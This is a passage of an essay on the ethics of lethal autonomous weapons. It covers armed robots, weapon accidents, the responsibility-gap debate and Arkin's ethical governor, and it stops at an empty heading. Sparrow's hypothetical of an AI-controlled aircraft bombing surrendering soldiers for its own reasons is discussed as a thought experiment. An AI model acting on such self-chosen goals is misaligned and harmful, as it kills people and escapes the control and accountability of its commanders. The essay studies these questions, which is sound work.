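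In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow later wrote that publicity about remotely controlled drones also drew attention to research on weapons that select targets without direct human oversight. Researchers expected remote control to lead to autonomy. In *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, Sparrow (2010) predicted an "arms race to autonomy", because the radio link to a human controller is a weak point and battles may become too fast for people to follow.

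Most military robots on the ground dealt with bombs. According to Canning and Dabringer, the American forces had almost no such robots at the start of the Iraq war and thousands by 2010. Few people objected to them, and Sparrow thought it would be wrong to send a soldier to do such a job if a robot could do it. In 2007 the US Army also sent three armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq. These small tracked vehicles carried machine guns that soldiers aimed and fired by remote control. As far as is publicly known, none of them fired at anyone there.

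South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun came closer to autonomy. A Samsung company unveiled it in 2006 for use on the border with North Korea. It could detect an intruder with cameras and heat sensors and demand a password. South Korean officials said a soldier would decide whether to shoot, but press reports differed on whether the gun could fire by itself.

### Accidents with automatic weapons

Critics could also point to older weapons that armies had automated because aircraft and missiles arrive too fast for people to aim at unaided. Four accidents come up often in this debate.

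| Case | Deaths | What was automatic | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | 290 | The Aegis system tracked an airliner | The crew took it for an attacking fighter, and the captain authorised the launch |
| Patriot and British Tornado, March 2003 | 2 | The computer classified the aircraft as a missile | The crew accepted this and fired |
| Patriot and American F/A-18, April 2003 | 1 | The computer reported a missile and, by later accounts, launched at it | Officers had ordered the launchers to be ready while the system was in automatic mode |
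| South African anti-aircraft gun, 2007 | 9 | The gun swung round and kept firing, apparently because a part broke | Soldiers were using live ammunition in an exercise, but nobody ordered that burst |

The *Vincennes* is a poor example of a machine that decided to kill, because a person was in the loop and made the mistake. The ship's radar data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, reported that it was descending towards them. The South African accident is more like the death of Robert Williams than an attack. Early press reports pointed to a possible software fault, while the official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, but the gun did not identify its victims as targets in either account.

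The two Patriot cases are more relevant. Asaro says both systems were in an automatic mode when they mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. That description fits the second case better than the first, because in the first the crew could have refused to fire. But the crew had very little time and no independent way to check the computer's identification, so their approval added little protection. Wiener had made the same point about off switches in 1960.

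These accidents became important to the debate only once people were already worried about armed robots and wanted evidence of what could go wrong. The *Vincennes* shot down the airliner 18 years before Asaro's essay, and nobody founded a field of robot ethics in response.

### Targets and grants

In October 2000, a year before Predator drones fired on anyone, the US Congress set a goal that a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft (those that attack far behind enemy lines) would be unmanned by 2010, and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. The armed forces missed both goals. The law specified "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so it did not require weapons that choose their own targets.

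The Army's plans were just as ambitious. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) opens with the Army's Future Combat Systems project, which aimed to have a "robot army" ready by 2012. The Pentagon cancelled the project in 2009, but even an unmet goal can change what people study. Roboticists could see where the grants would be, and philosophers could cite an official date for what had looked like science fiction.

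Sparrow suggested that governments wanted such robots partly because anti-war movements had made it harder to keep public support for a war once soldiers were killed. Generals hoped robots would let them fight long wars without losing that support. He called this a perverse consequence of humanist values, because the concern for life did not extend to people in the countries where the wars took place. He also gave less principled reasons: defence ministers like to boast of advanced weapons, equipment makers pay for election campaigns, and officials fund robots that look good in PowerPoint presentations.

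Some of this money reached the researchers who wrote about ethics. Bekey writes in *Robots and Ethics* that most of his funding came from the civilian National Science Foundation. In the 1990s he also received several large Defense Department grants and contracts, which helped support his laboratory and doctoral students. As he grew uncomfortable with military work, he joined the IEEE's committee on robot ethics. He and Lin, a philosopher, later applied for a grant, and the Office of Naval Research paid for their report on the ethics of military robots. The US Army's research office funded Arkin's work on the ethical governor.

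Military funding for robotics also drew opponents into the debate. Sparrow had been writing about robot pets when he noticed how much robotics research the military funded, which was one of the things that led him to write "Killer Robots". Asaro was invited to write about robot ethics because of *Love Machine*, his documentary about robots and emotions. His first aim was to prevent harm, and while researching the paper he found that military robots were the most obvious source of it and received "by far the most funding".

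The other interviews in Dabringer's collection give different motives. Altmann (2010), who founded an arms-control committee with Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow, cites the number of non-combatants dying in remote-controlled attacks and the prospect that computers would soon decide whom to kill. Sullins (2010), in *Aspects of Telerobotic Systems*, says that when he was a doctoral student, shortly before the attacks of September 2001, he was already uneasy about the military uses of his research. Singer (2010), in *The Future of War*, had loved science fiction as a boy and kept hearing about robots from friends in the armed forces.

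Three of these six (Asaro, Bekey and Sparrow) mention military funding when they explain how they came to the subject. The interviewees were recalling their motives some years later, and Dabringer chose them because they worked on unmanned systems. The Austrian defence ministry published the book, and the interviewer asked several of them directly about military robots. People who had kept working on robot nurses might have given different reasons. Even so, the interviews are the best available evidence about motives, and they suggest that funding mattered more than any particular weapon or accident.

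Funding for the ethics itself was probably less important. Asaro complained that medical ethics, and even the ethics of nanotechnology, seemed to have more money and more influence on policy. Only a few groups were organising conferences and publications on computing and philosophy, and he thought most of the people working on military robots were in Dabringer's collection. In a field that small, the interests of three or four people can change what it appears to be about.

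### What war offered philosophers

War was also easier to argue about than many other uses of robots. The care-home resident in the Sparrows' example becomes lonely over months after a robot replaces the cleaner who used to visit her. There is no rule on how much company she is entitled to, and the home can rehire the cleaner. In war, there is a written rule against attacking civilians. If a robot shoots one, investigators can ask what happened at the moment it fired, and nobody can undo the harm.

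Bekey gives an example of a dilemma the rules can produce. A commander orders a robot to destroy a house where dangerous enemy soldiers are hiding. The robot's sensors show that many children are also inside, and its programming tells it to avoid civilian deaths as far as possible. Bekey expected that a computer of the time would lock up, freezing the robot. An engineer could prevent this by ranking one instruction above the other, but she would have to decide how many children's lives the target is worth, or find someone who could.

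Armed robots also raised new questions about existing rules. Sparrow had counted at least 23 ethical issues with robotic weapons, and he thought the most important was what the legal scholar Paul Kahn calls "riskless warfare". Soldiers have traditionally been allowed to kill enemy soldiers partly because the enemy threatens them. A drone operator thousands of kilometres away is in no danger from the fighter on her screen. Kahn suggests that the standards of policing should then apply, so that she could target people only for their current involvement in war crimes.

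Sparrow was not sure that this follows. Soldiers have traditionally been allowed to attack sleeping enemies, who are a threat only in the sense that they might fight tomorrow. Still, he thought there was some difference between an enemy who might fight tomorrow and one who wants to fight but has no means of reaching his opponent.

Philosophers had a professional reason to take up questions about armed robots. Asaro said that people often accuse philosophers of navel-gazing, and that these robots offered interesting problems with urgent practical consequences. He also warned that philosophers' arguments could end up justifying some terrible new weapon.

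These attractions better explain why philosophers stayed with the subject than why they took it up when they did. The rule against attacking civilians is much older than the Predator drone, so it can't explain the timing. The attractions aren't unique to war either, since medicine also has written principles, identifiable decisions and irreversible harm, though its machines are not meant to kill. The rules of war are also less clear in practice than on paper. Asaro argued that the most frequent use of armed robots in Pakistan fell outside just war theory altogether, because there was no war.

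### Warnings and a bestseller

The public heard about this mainly from two people. In August 2007 Sharkey warned in the *Guardian* that armies wanted to let machines decide whom to kill. In January 2009 Peter W. Singer, an expert on war at the Brookings Institution, published *Wired for War*, which described the robots already in use in Iraq and Afghanistan and became a bestseller.

Brandeis University's *Is It Ethical to Use Robots in War?* quotes an interview in which Singer is asked who would get the blame if an autonomous robot mistakenly killed twenty girls playing football. Singer said that he had asked the military, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch this sort of question, and that nobody knew. In his book, two senior people at Human Rights Watch argue over which rules might help, with one citing the Geneva Conventions and the other the Prime Directive from *Star Trek*.

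Singer also said that roboticists were not wrestling with the ethics of their work, "except in isolated instances". This was harsh on Veruggio, whose colleagues had been holding meetings since 2004. But if someone who had written a book about military robots called their efforts isolated, the Roadmap was probably little known beyond the people who wrote it.

Asaro's and Sparrow's papers came out before Sharkey's warning and well before Singer's book, so publicity cannot have started the shift among researchers. But it did bring in people who would never have read a philosophy journal. Brandeis University, for instance, took an interest partly because Foster-Miller, the company that made SWORDS, was in the same Massachusetts town.

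The publicity also made the machines sound more independent than they were. Cummins (2010), in *The Age of the Killer Robots*, told Austrian radio listeners that the killer robot of the *Terminator* films was "here already". His first example, C-RAM, is an automatic gun that can select and fire at targets, but those targets are incoming rockets and mortar shells. Most of the robots that killed people had a human operator. According to Asaro, conventional air strikes and commando raids had killed far more civilians in Afghanistan than drones had, although this was partly because armed drones had flown fewer missions.

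Some experts thought the alarm was overblown. Dennis Gormley, a missile specialist quoted by Brandeis University, said that air force officers tend to resist technology that might make pilots obsolete. This was a sensible point, and it fits the missed targets. He also thought that no terrorist group could turn a build-it-yourself aeroplane into a drone carrying several hundred pounds of explosives. Later events undercut that reassurance. By 2016 the Islamic State was attacking people with small shop-bought drones, which needed much less engineering than the aircraft he had in mind.

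### Did killing get too much attention?

Money and alarm, rather than importance, may have pushed killing ahead of care, privacy and work. Even Bekey, who had helped write the Navy-funded report, was increasingly concerned that people were neglecting the ethics of robots in health care. He and his colleagues had asked the National Science Foundation to fund a study involving real rehabilitation robots and their patients.

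The number of machines also supports the objection. According to Canning and Dabringer, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner had sold over two million of them by 2008, or nearly 300 for each unmanned aircraft the American forces had in 2010. Industry was using about a million robots. Yet the 2011 review in the IEEE's magazine gave a long section to lethal robots, although fully autonomous ones were not yet fighting, and left out unemployment for lack of space.

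The number of robots is a bad measure of how much they matter. Unlike someone who buys a robot vacuum cleaner, a farmer living under a drone did not choose the machine, cannot get rid of it, and will probably never get a hearing in the courts of the country that sent it. It also made sense to discuss autonomous weapons before they were common, because an army that relies on a weapon will be much less willing to give it up.

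Asaro also describes a political danger that has no equivalent in robot nursing, and he credits the idea to Hannah Arendt. A tyrant with a human army needs many people to cooperate, but robots could let a small group rule a large population or commit genocide with fewer collaborators.

Sparrow gives another reason why care could wait, which is that he did not expect robots to be useful in homes any time soon. People are unpredictable, a robot strong enough to help them would be heavy and dangerous, and it would have to compete with underpaid human carers. War suited robots better because it is easier for a robot to shoot someone than to help them, armies can order their own people to stay out of the way, and defence budgets can absorb the cost. He was largely right about homes for at least the next decade.

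The attention to killing was therefore reasonable, although military funding had a lot to do with it. It did not completely displace care, since Sparrow and Sharkey wrote about both. The objection is strongest for work. Robots had been replacing factory workers for decades, yet this got less attention in robot ethics than weapons that hardly existed.

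## The condition that someone be responsible, 2004–2026

One condition for letting a robot kill is that someone be responsible for the deaths it causes. If a soldier shoots a prisoner, a court can try the soldier, and perhaps the officer who gave the order. If a robot shoots the prisoner, and everyone who built, bought and deployed it took reasonable care, there may be nobody to try. The term for this problem, the responsibility gap, comes from a paper mostly about lifts, Mars rovers and toy dogs.

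### Matthias and machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, a computer programmer who turned to philosophy, started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, a person has to know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the user by explaining what the machine will do. If someone burns down their house with a normal candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled rover in a Martian sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. People treat the loss as an accident and share the cost.

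Matthias then imagined a rover that steers itself. Each time it crosses a patch of ground, it stores a picture and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, so it can avoid similar places. The rover later drives into a hole. The technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover was acting on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias saw the same problem in a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child.

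He traced the loss of control to the way engineers build such machines. If a program follows written rules, someone can find a faulty rule and correct it. A neural network stores information as a large set of numbers, so engineers can test how it behaves but can't look up what it has learned. In reinforcement learning, a machine improves by trial and error, often while it is already at work. It has to make mistakes to learn, and its behavior may change after it has been tested.

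One of Matthias's weaker examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its designers chose to risk more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if users knew the program's limits. But the designers foresaw and chose these errors, so they could explain and defend that choice to a frightened patient.

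Matthias also dismissed statistics too quickly. He accepted that a maker may know how often its lifts will perform badly, but did not think this helped settle who is responsible for a particular failure. Much of the later debate is about whether he was right, because a commander may know how often a weapon goes wrong without knowing when it will.

The paper attracted little attention at first. The Irish Times (2023) quotes John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, calling it "an obscure article in an obscure journal". Matthias mentioned missiles only in passing. He thought that society could not do without learning machines and that morality and the law would therefore have to adapt. Robert Sparrow, who did not cite him, drew the opposite conclusion about weapons.

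### Sparrow's argument

In "Killer Robots", Sparrow imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. Nothing went wrong with its targeting or its orders. It had reasons, though bad ones. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it wanted to frighten other soldiers or avenge some destroyed robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom to charge here. His argument runs roughly as follows:

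1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can normally be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, its programmers are not responsible for what it chooses to do.
3. The officer who sent it out is not responsible either.
4. Nor is the weapon itself.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So nobody is responsible for the deaths that such a weapon causes.
7. So no army may use it.

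Sparrow supports the first premise with an argument about respect. He argues that an army owes its enemies at least that somebody answers for the decision to kill them, and that if nobody does, it treats them like vermin. Their relatives should also be able to find out who was responsible and why. He adds, on practical grounds, that the laws of war would do little good if prosecutors could not identify those who broke them. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that make this normal, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with landmines.

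If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on the risk. A weapon that learns may also act more on its experience than on its original program. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies would rather hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this if the weapon is merely unpredictable. But an autonomous weapon is supposed to choose its own targets, and the more the choice is its own, the less fair it is to punish an officer for it.

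The last candidate for responsibility is the weapon itself. Sparrow holds that an agent can be responsible only if punishing it would make sense. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. Its suffering would also have to matter morally, so that people who had punished an innocent robot would feel they had seriously wronged it. There would be little point in sending such a robot to die in a soldier's place, because its death would matter as much as the soldier's.

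Sparrow uses child soldiers to show how an agent can make choices without being responsible for them. A ten-year-old with a rifle decides whom to shoot, so his commander does not control each shot. But the boy does not understand killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. Sparrow expects robots to become more than tools in the same way, but he doubts that they will ever be responsible for what they do.

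Sparrow's conclusion leaves armies one option, which is to punish the commander anyway. He objects that this would be unjust to the commander, so using the weapon would wrong either its victims or the commander. He was more accommodating a few years later, in his interview for Dabringer's collection. He said that if armies do use such weapons, they must make commanders strictly liable for the results. He still worried that this would be unfair, but he also worried that nobody would be held responsible.

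### Does the machine really choose?

The argument covers only weapons that make their own decisions in a strong sense. In the interview, Sparrow excluded remote-controlled drones, because the operator does the killing, and robots that merely react to their surroundings, which he compared to landmines. The second group includes any robot without consciousness or a will of its own, however sophisticated its computer, and some person is usually responsible for what such a robot does. He said that no military robot of the time came anywhere near the kind he had in mind. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) similarly argue in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that the robot has to be sophisticated enough to choose its own goals but unable to feel pleasure or pain.

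So Sparrow's argument does not rule out weapons like those in use when he wrote, such as a missile that recognises tanks by their sound, because they do not choose their own goals. Matthias's version covers far more machines, because it requires only that learning makes them unpredictable. It is also easier to dispute, since a man who lets off fireworks in a dry forest is responsible for the fire even though he can't predict which tree will catch fire.

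*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's responsibility gap, arguing that it rests on an incoherent assumption. One could support this by arguing that either a machine makes a real decision and is responsible for it, or it doesn't and the people behind it are responsible. Child soldiers are a good counterexample, since they make real decisions but are not fully responsible for them.

One might also doubt that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, since a murderer who dies before his trial is still guilty. Sparrow replies that punishing him would at least have been appropriate, whereas nobody can say what it would mean to punish a missile. The philosophers Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven suggested reprogramming a robot that had behaved badly. Champagne and Tonkens answer that this might prevent the next atrocity but would leave nobody responsible for the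 first. They also don't think punishing companies is a helpful precedent, because a fine hurts a company only through the people who lose money.

### Can a commander answer for a risk?

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, attacks the premise about the commander. In his version of the case, a drone on patrol bombs surrendering soldiers because it mistakes them for lawful targets. He says that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she could give that meets two requirements:

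- If she gives the order, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations.
- If she does not give it, the outcome does not occur in any of them.

The commander does not control the bombing of this column, because on another day the same order might have led to an uneventful patrol. But suppose the drone attacks the wrong people on one patrol in 200. She creates that risk by sending the drone out and avoids it by keeping the drone on the ground, so she controls the risk. Himmelreich concludes that she has enough control to be responsible, although responsibility also depends on other things, such as what she knew. His argument applies only if she has a real choice, so an officer whose superior orders her to launch the drone may have a better excuse than the superior.

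This is a good answer to Matthias but a less complete one to Sparrow. If two commanders send out identical drones and only one drone attacks prisoners, both commanders have made the same decision, and it seems odd that only one of them is responsible for a massacre. But the law accepts this kind of luck elsewhere. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian faces a much longer sentence than one who gets home safely.

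Champagne and Tonkens make a bolder proposal, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A senior officer or politician would agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the robots do, in exchange for the prestige of the job. They say that informed consent makes this different from scapegoating, and they do not endorse using the robots. The arrangement would give families someone to hold to account, and a politician or officer who had agreed to it would have a strong reason to ask how well the robots had done in tests. But consenting to take responsibility for a wrong does not make someone guilty of it, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence is not guilty of his burglary.

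*Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke, 2013) divides responsibility among the weapon's creators and the military and civilian superiors in the chain of command. This works well if several people each made a mistake, as in the earlier case of the sentry gun that misidentified a farmer's spade as a rifle. It does not help if everyone took proper care, because then there is no blame to divide.

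### Simpson and Müller's reply

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), the most thorough reply to Sparrow, Simpson and Müller think he is wrong about both child soldiers and what justice in war requires. They do not try to find a culprit for every death.

They accept that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for a death caused by an agent who is not yet fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger, in England. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully to blame. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for what those children did, and so are his adult lieutenants. Giving a dangerous tool to someone who isn't competent to use it is at least negligent, like lending a learner a car and staying at home. Commanders and politicians who send out a nearly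 autonomous robot are therefore responsible for its unjust killings.

Simpson and Müller think less autonomous robots leave a different gap in responsibility, which they illustrate with the example of a bridge. Someone has to weigh the cost of making the bridge stronger against the danger of a collapse, and decide how reliable it must be. They call this required reliability the *tolerance level*. The bridge might have to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and the official who inspected the bridge probably is too. But nobody is to blame if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years and the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

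With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether they are reliable enough. Suppose regulators allow an anti-malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. If one patient, Andy, hallucinates, regulators have to count the other cases before they know whether the drug meets the standard. If it does, the company is not blameworthy, but it is still responsible in the sense that it may owe Andy compensation for knowingly selling something that can cause harm.

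A government would set the permitted error rate for armed robots, engineers would build the robots to meet it, and commanders would use them only in approved conditions. Anyone who neglected their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if the rules allowed one civilian death for every 100 fighters attacked, and everyone followed them, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. Simpson and Müller would say that the robot had infringed the civilian's right to life without violating it, as may happen when someone diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one.

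The obvious complaint is that the army is protecting its soldiers at the expense of foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller answer it with four imaginary policies, two of them borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman. They imagine twenty million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are likely if nobody acts.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
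| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of everyone else. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes nobody less safe. Policy H would be fairer than G, but Simpson and Müller think robots can't provide an equivalent, because they remove soldiers from danger completely and leave civilians at the same risk as before. The realistic choice is between G and the wars people fight now.

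They therefore set two conditions. Civilians' risk of unjust death must be lower from an army with robots than from an army of humans, and it must be as low as the technology allows. They expected some robots to meet these conditions under water, in air combat and in nearly empty country, and perhaps against armoured vehicles crossing into eastern Ukraine. They advised regulating robots rather than banning them, but left open whether armies should use them, since robots might, for instance, make governments too ready to go to war.

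### How Sparrow's side can answer

Simpson and Müller's two replies do not cover a robot that chooses its own goals but has done better than human soldiers in every test. Kony is responsible because he armed children even though they are bad at a soldier's job. Sending out this robot is not negligent, so if it bombs prisoners one day, the comparison with Kony does not identify anyone to blame. The comparison with the bridge doesn't fit either, because a flood does not aim at anyone. Many people who could accept a permitted rate of malfunction would not accept a permitted rate of deliberate massacres. Their replies work better for robots whose goals people have fixed, which are also the robots that armies are more likely to have.

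Matthias's point about learning is a problem for them even there. A drug's chemistry stays the same after regulators approve it, but a weapon that keeps learning may come to behave differently from how it did when inspectors tested it. An army could stop the learning before deployment and repeat the tests after every update, but the enemy can still change tactics, so an error rate measured on a test range may soon be inaccurate in a war.

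The comparison of risks also depends on which attacks are counted. Suppose a raid by soldiers kills two civilians on average, and a raid by robots kills one. If a government that no longer fears losing soldiers orders 30 raids instead of 10, civilian deaths rise from 20 to 30, even though each raid kills fewer civilians. So *r₂* should cover the whole war, including attacks that would not have happened without robots.

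Sparrow later put more weight on respect than on responsibility. In *Robots and respect* he granted that there is an ethical case for letting weapons choose targets in some settings, but objected that using them fails to show respect for the enemy. A response with the same title argued that the difference between these weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Simpson and Müller had already answered an earlier form of the objection by pointing to artillery, which most people accept although it kills indirectly and in large numbers. They also expected people to get used to killer robots, as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. That comparison is weaker than the one with artillery, because people can also get used to things that are wrong.

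### Blame, liability and punishment

Later writers distinguished several meanings of "responsibility", which removes part of the disagreement. Himmelreich distinguishes being blameworthy from being *answerable*, which means having to explain one's actions and perhaps apologise for the harm. In 2016 Danaher described a *retribution gap*, in which people want to see a wrongdoer punished but no one is culpable. Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017) treats Sparrow's argument as the classic statement of the wider problem.

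Suppose a licensed drone bombs surrendering soldiers even though everyone took proper care. The government can compensate the families without proof that anyone was at fault, so there need not be a liability gap. The commander can explain why she sent the drone, so someone is answerable. But nobody is blameworthy, and a court could not justly punish anyone. If the families or the public still want someone punished, there is a retribution gap too, and the army may be tempted to close it by punishing the most junior person involved.

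Sparrow's first premise is plausible if it means that someone must answer for each death, but much less plausible if it means that someone must be culpable. A soldier who kills a lawful target is responsible for the death but not culpable. Soldiers also kill civilians through honest mistakes, and few people conclude that armies must give up rifles. But if the premise requires only that someone answer for each death, a commander can usually do so, and the argument no longer supports a ban.

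A person can't fully meet the condition of responsibility if she does not know why the weapon attacked. Sparrow thought that relatives were entitled to reasons as well as the name of the person responsible, and "the software classified him as a target" is hardly a reason. Ronald Arkin's proposal to have robots record who authorised them, and on what grounds, would do more to identify that person than to explain the attack.

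### Whom people blame

The retribution gap depends partly on how people react, which psychologists can test. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz reported three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. In different versions, the decision fell to a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence. Seventy-two per cent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgments about the artificial intelligence, and 51% about the drone. Among those who were comfortable, more than 80% thought the strike should go ahead, whichever was deciding. But they blamed humans and machines differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command.

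In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested Sparrow's example on people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

Many of these participants didn't share Sparrow's difficulty in taking seriously the idea of blaming a machine. That doesn't make them right, and they might answer differently if a drone had killed their brother. But the results support Asaro's and Bryson's fear that institutions could use robots to deflect blame, since the public may accept the excuse.

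### Human-machine teams and institutional choices

Recent legal work is less concerned with robots that choose their own goals. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who had defended autonomous weapons partly because they might be more accurate than people. It objects that many armies combine humans and machines rather than simply choosing between them. It warns that unless lawyers rethink the rules on accountability, gaps will become inevitable and responsibility will fall on the wrong people.

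Sparrow had anticipated this problem in 2007, when he described a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons that mark other aircraft as friends or enemies. If the computer marks a friend as an enemy, the pilot still makes the final decision to fire, but it is hard to blame him for trusting the screen. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was in much the same position. Human approval therefore doesn't guarantee that the right person, or anyone, will be to blame.

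*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology itself. This is convincing for many weapons. An army decides whether a weapon keeps learning in the field, how many seconds an operator has to check a target, and what records to keep. If it buys a system that nobody can explain, it can't reasonably claim afterwards that the result was unforeseeable. But the argument is too strong if it covers every case, because careful institutions have accidents too. Even when an institution chose badly, hundreds of officials may have made the choice over ten years, and a criminal court may find no individual it can fairly convict.

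## The condition that robots fight at least as lawfully as soldiers, 2006–2026

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed that a robot may kill if it obeys the laws of war better than human soldiers do. This condition concerns the killing itself rather than who is to blame for it. Arkin makes the case in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. In 2008 he told The New York Times that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". He called this a research hypothesis, so he was claiming that engineers could build such robots, not that they already had.

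A robot could meet Arkin's condition and still sometimes kill the wrong person, as long as soldiers did so more often. His best reason for optimism is that a robot has no life to lose. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may have half a second to decide whether to shoot. If he kills him and finds that the man was only reaching for his papers, he can plead self-defence. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that a robot does not need that defence and should value civilians' lives above its own survival. They admit that nobody can guarantee armies would build robots that way.

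### The soldiers' survey

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a US Army survey. In 2006 an Army mental-health team in Iraq gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, and for the first time included questions about battlefield ethics.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
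| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| I have damaged Iraqi property when it wasn't necessary | 9% | 12% |
| I have hit or kicked a non-combatant when it wasn't necessary | 4% | 7% |
| I have faced an ethical situation in which I didn't know what to do | 28% | 31% |

Well over a third of the troops surveyed thought torture should be allowed if it would save a comrade's life. Angry troops were about twice as likely as calmer ones to report mistreating civilians. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) rely on the same survey in *Robots in War* and add that the Army's next survey gave similar results.

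These figures support part of Arkin's argument. A soldier who kicked a man he knew to be a civilian did so because he lost his temper, not because he misidentified the man, and a robot does not get angry.

The survey is much less useful as a baseline for killing. The questions about troops' own misconduct covered insults, property and blows, so the answers don't show how often soldiers shot civilians unlawfully. A soldier's belief that civilians deserve no respect doesn't show that he has shot one, and soldiers who have might not admit it even anonymously. The survey also covers only one country's troops in a particularly bitter year of one war. Arkin needs a figure such as the number of unlawful deaths per hundred attacks, for both soldiers and robots in similar conditions, and the survey provides neither figure.

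Soldiers can also improve. In 2011 Army doctors reported in The Lancet that soldiers in one brigade admitted to less misconduct after training in battlefield ethics. If training works, robots should have to do better than well-trained soldiers.

### How the ethical governor works

Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) introduced Arkin's work by asking what should replace Asimov's laws in a combat robot. Arkin had given his answer in a 117-page technical report in 2007. Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) reproduces the report's conclusion, where Arkin calls his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

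The design starts with the set of everything the robot could do in a given situation. Suppose a drone has spotted an enemy tank parked near a school. It could fly on, report the tank, fire a small missile or drop a large bomb. The missile and the bomb are both lethal, and the bomb would also destroy the school. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs 2010), a set of course slides, goes through Arkin's formal version. The lethal responses are a subset of *P*, the set of possible responses, and the ethical lethal responses are a subset of the lethal ones. The robot must never carry out a lethal response outside the ethical subset. In this case, it may fire the missile but not drop the bomb.

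Two kinds of constraint determine which lethal responses are ethical. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and forbid acts such as attacking a hospital. Obligations come from the orders for a particular mission, such as an order to attack enemy convoys in a certain valley. The robot may use lethal force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Arkin and his colleagues insist on an obligation because it makes someone write down in advance what the robot is supposed to attack.

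Arkin's rule for robots is stricter than the rule for soldiers, who may usually shoot any lawful target, but it also removes the freedom to show mercy. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and let him go because he was bathing or holding up his trousers as he ran. The law allowed them to shoot but did not require it. Arkin's robot would have to shoot if its orders covered that enemy and no prohibition protected him.

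The *ethical governor* is the part of the program that applies the constraints. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It stands between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons, and it works in four steps:

1. It checks whether the robot is sure enough of what the target is. The sensors supply a label, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty, which has to reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
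2. It checks every prohibition, and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
3. It checks the obligations, and blocks the attack if none of them applies.
4. It looks for a weapon and an aiming point that keep the expected harm to civilians within a limit. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

The limit in the last step depends on how important the target is, on a scale from 1 to 5. The prototype used this table:

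| Importance of the target | Most civilian harm allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The values were made up for the demonstration. A real army would have to decide how many deaths count as "low" and which targets deserve a 5, much as someone would have to set the strengths of Asimov's laws. The program can then apply the table, but whoever filled it in has already made most of the judgment about proportionality.

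### Fighters at a cemetery

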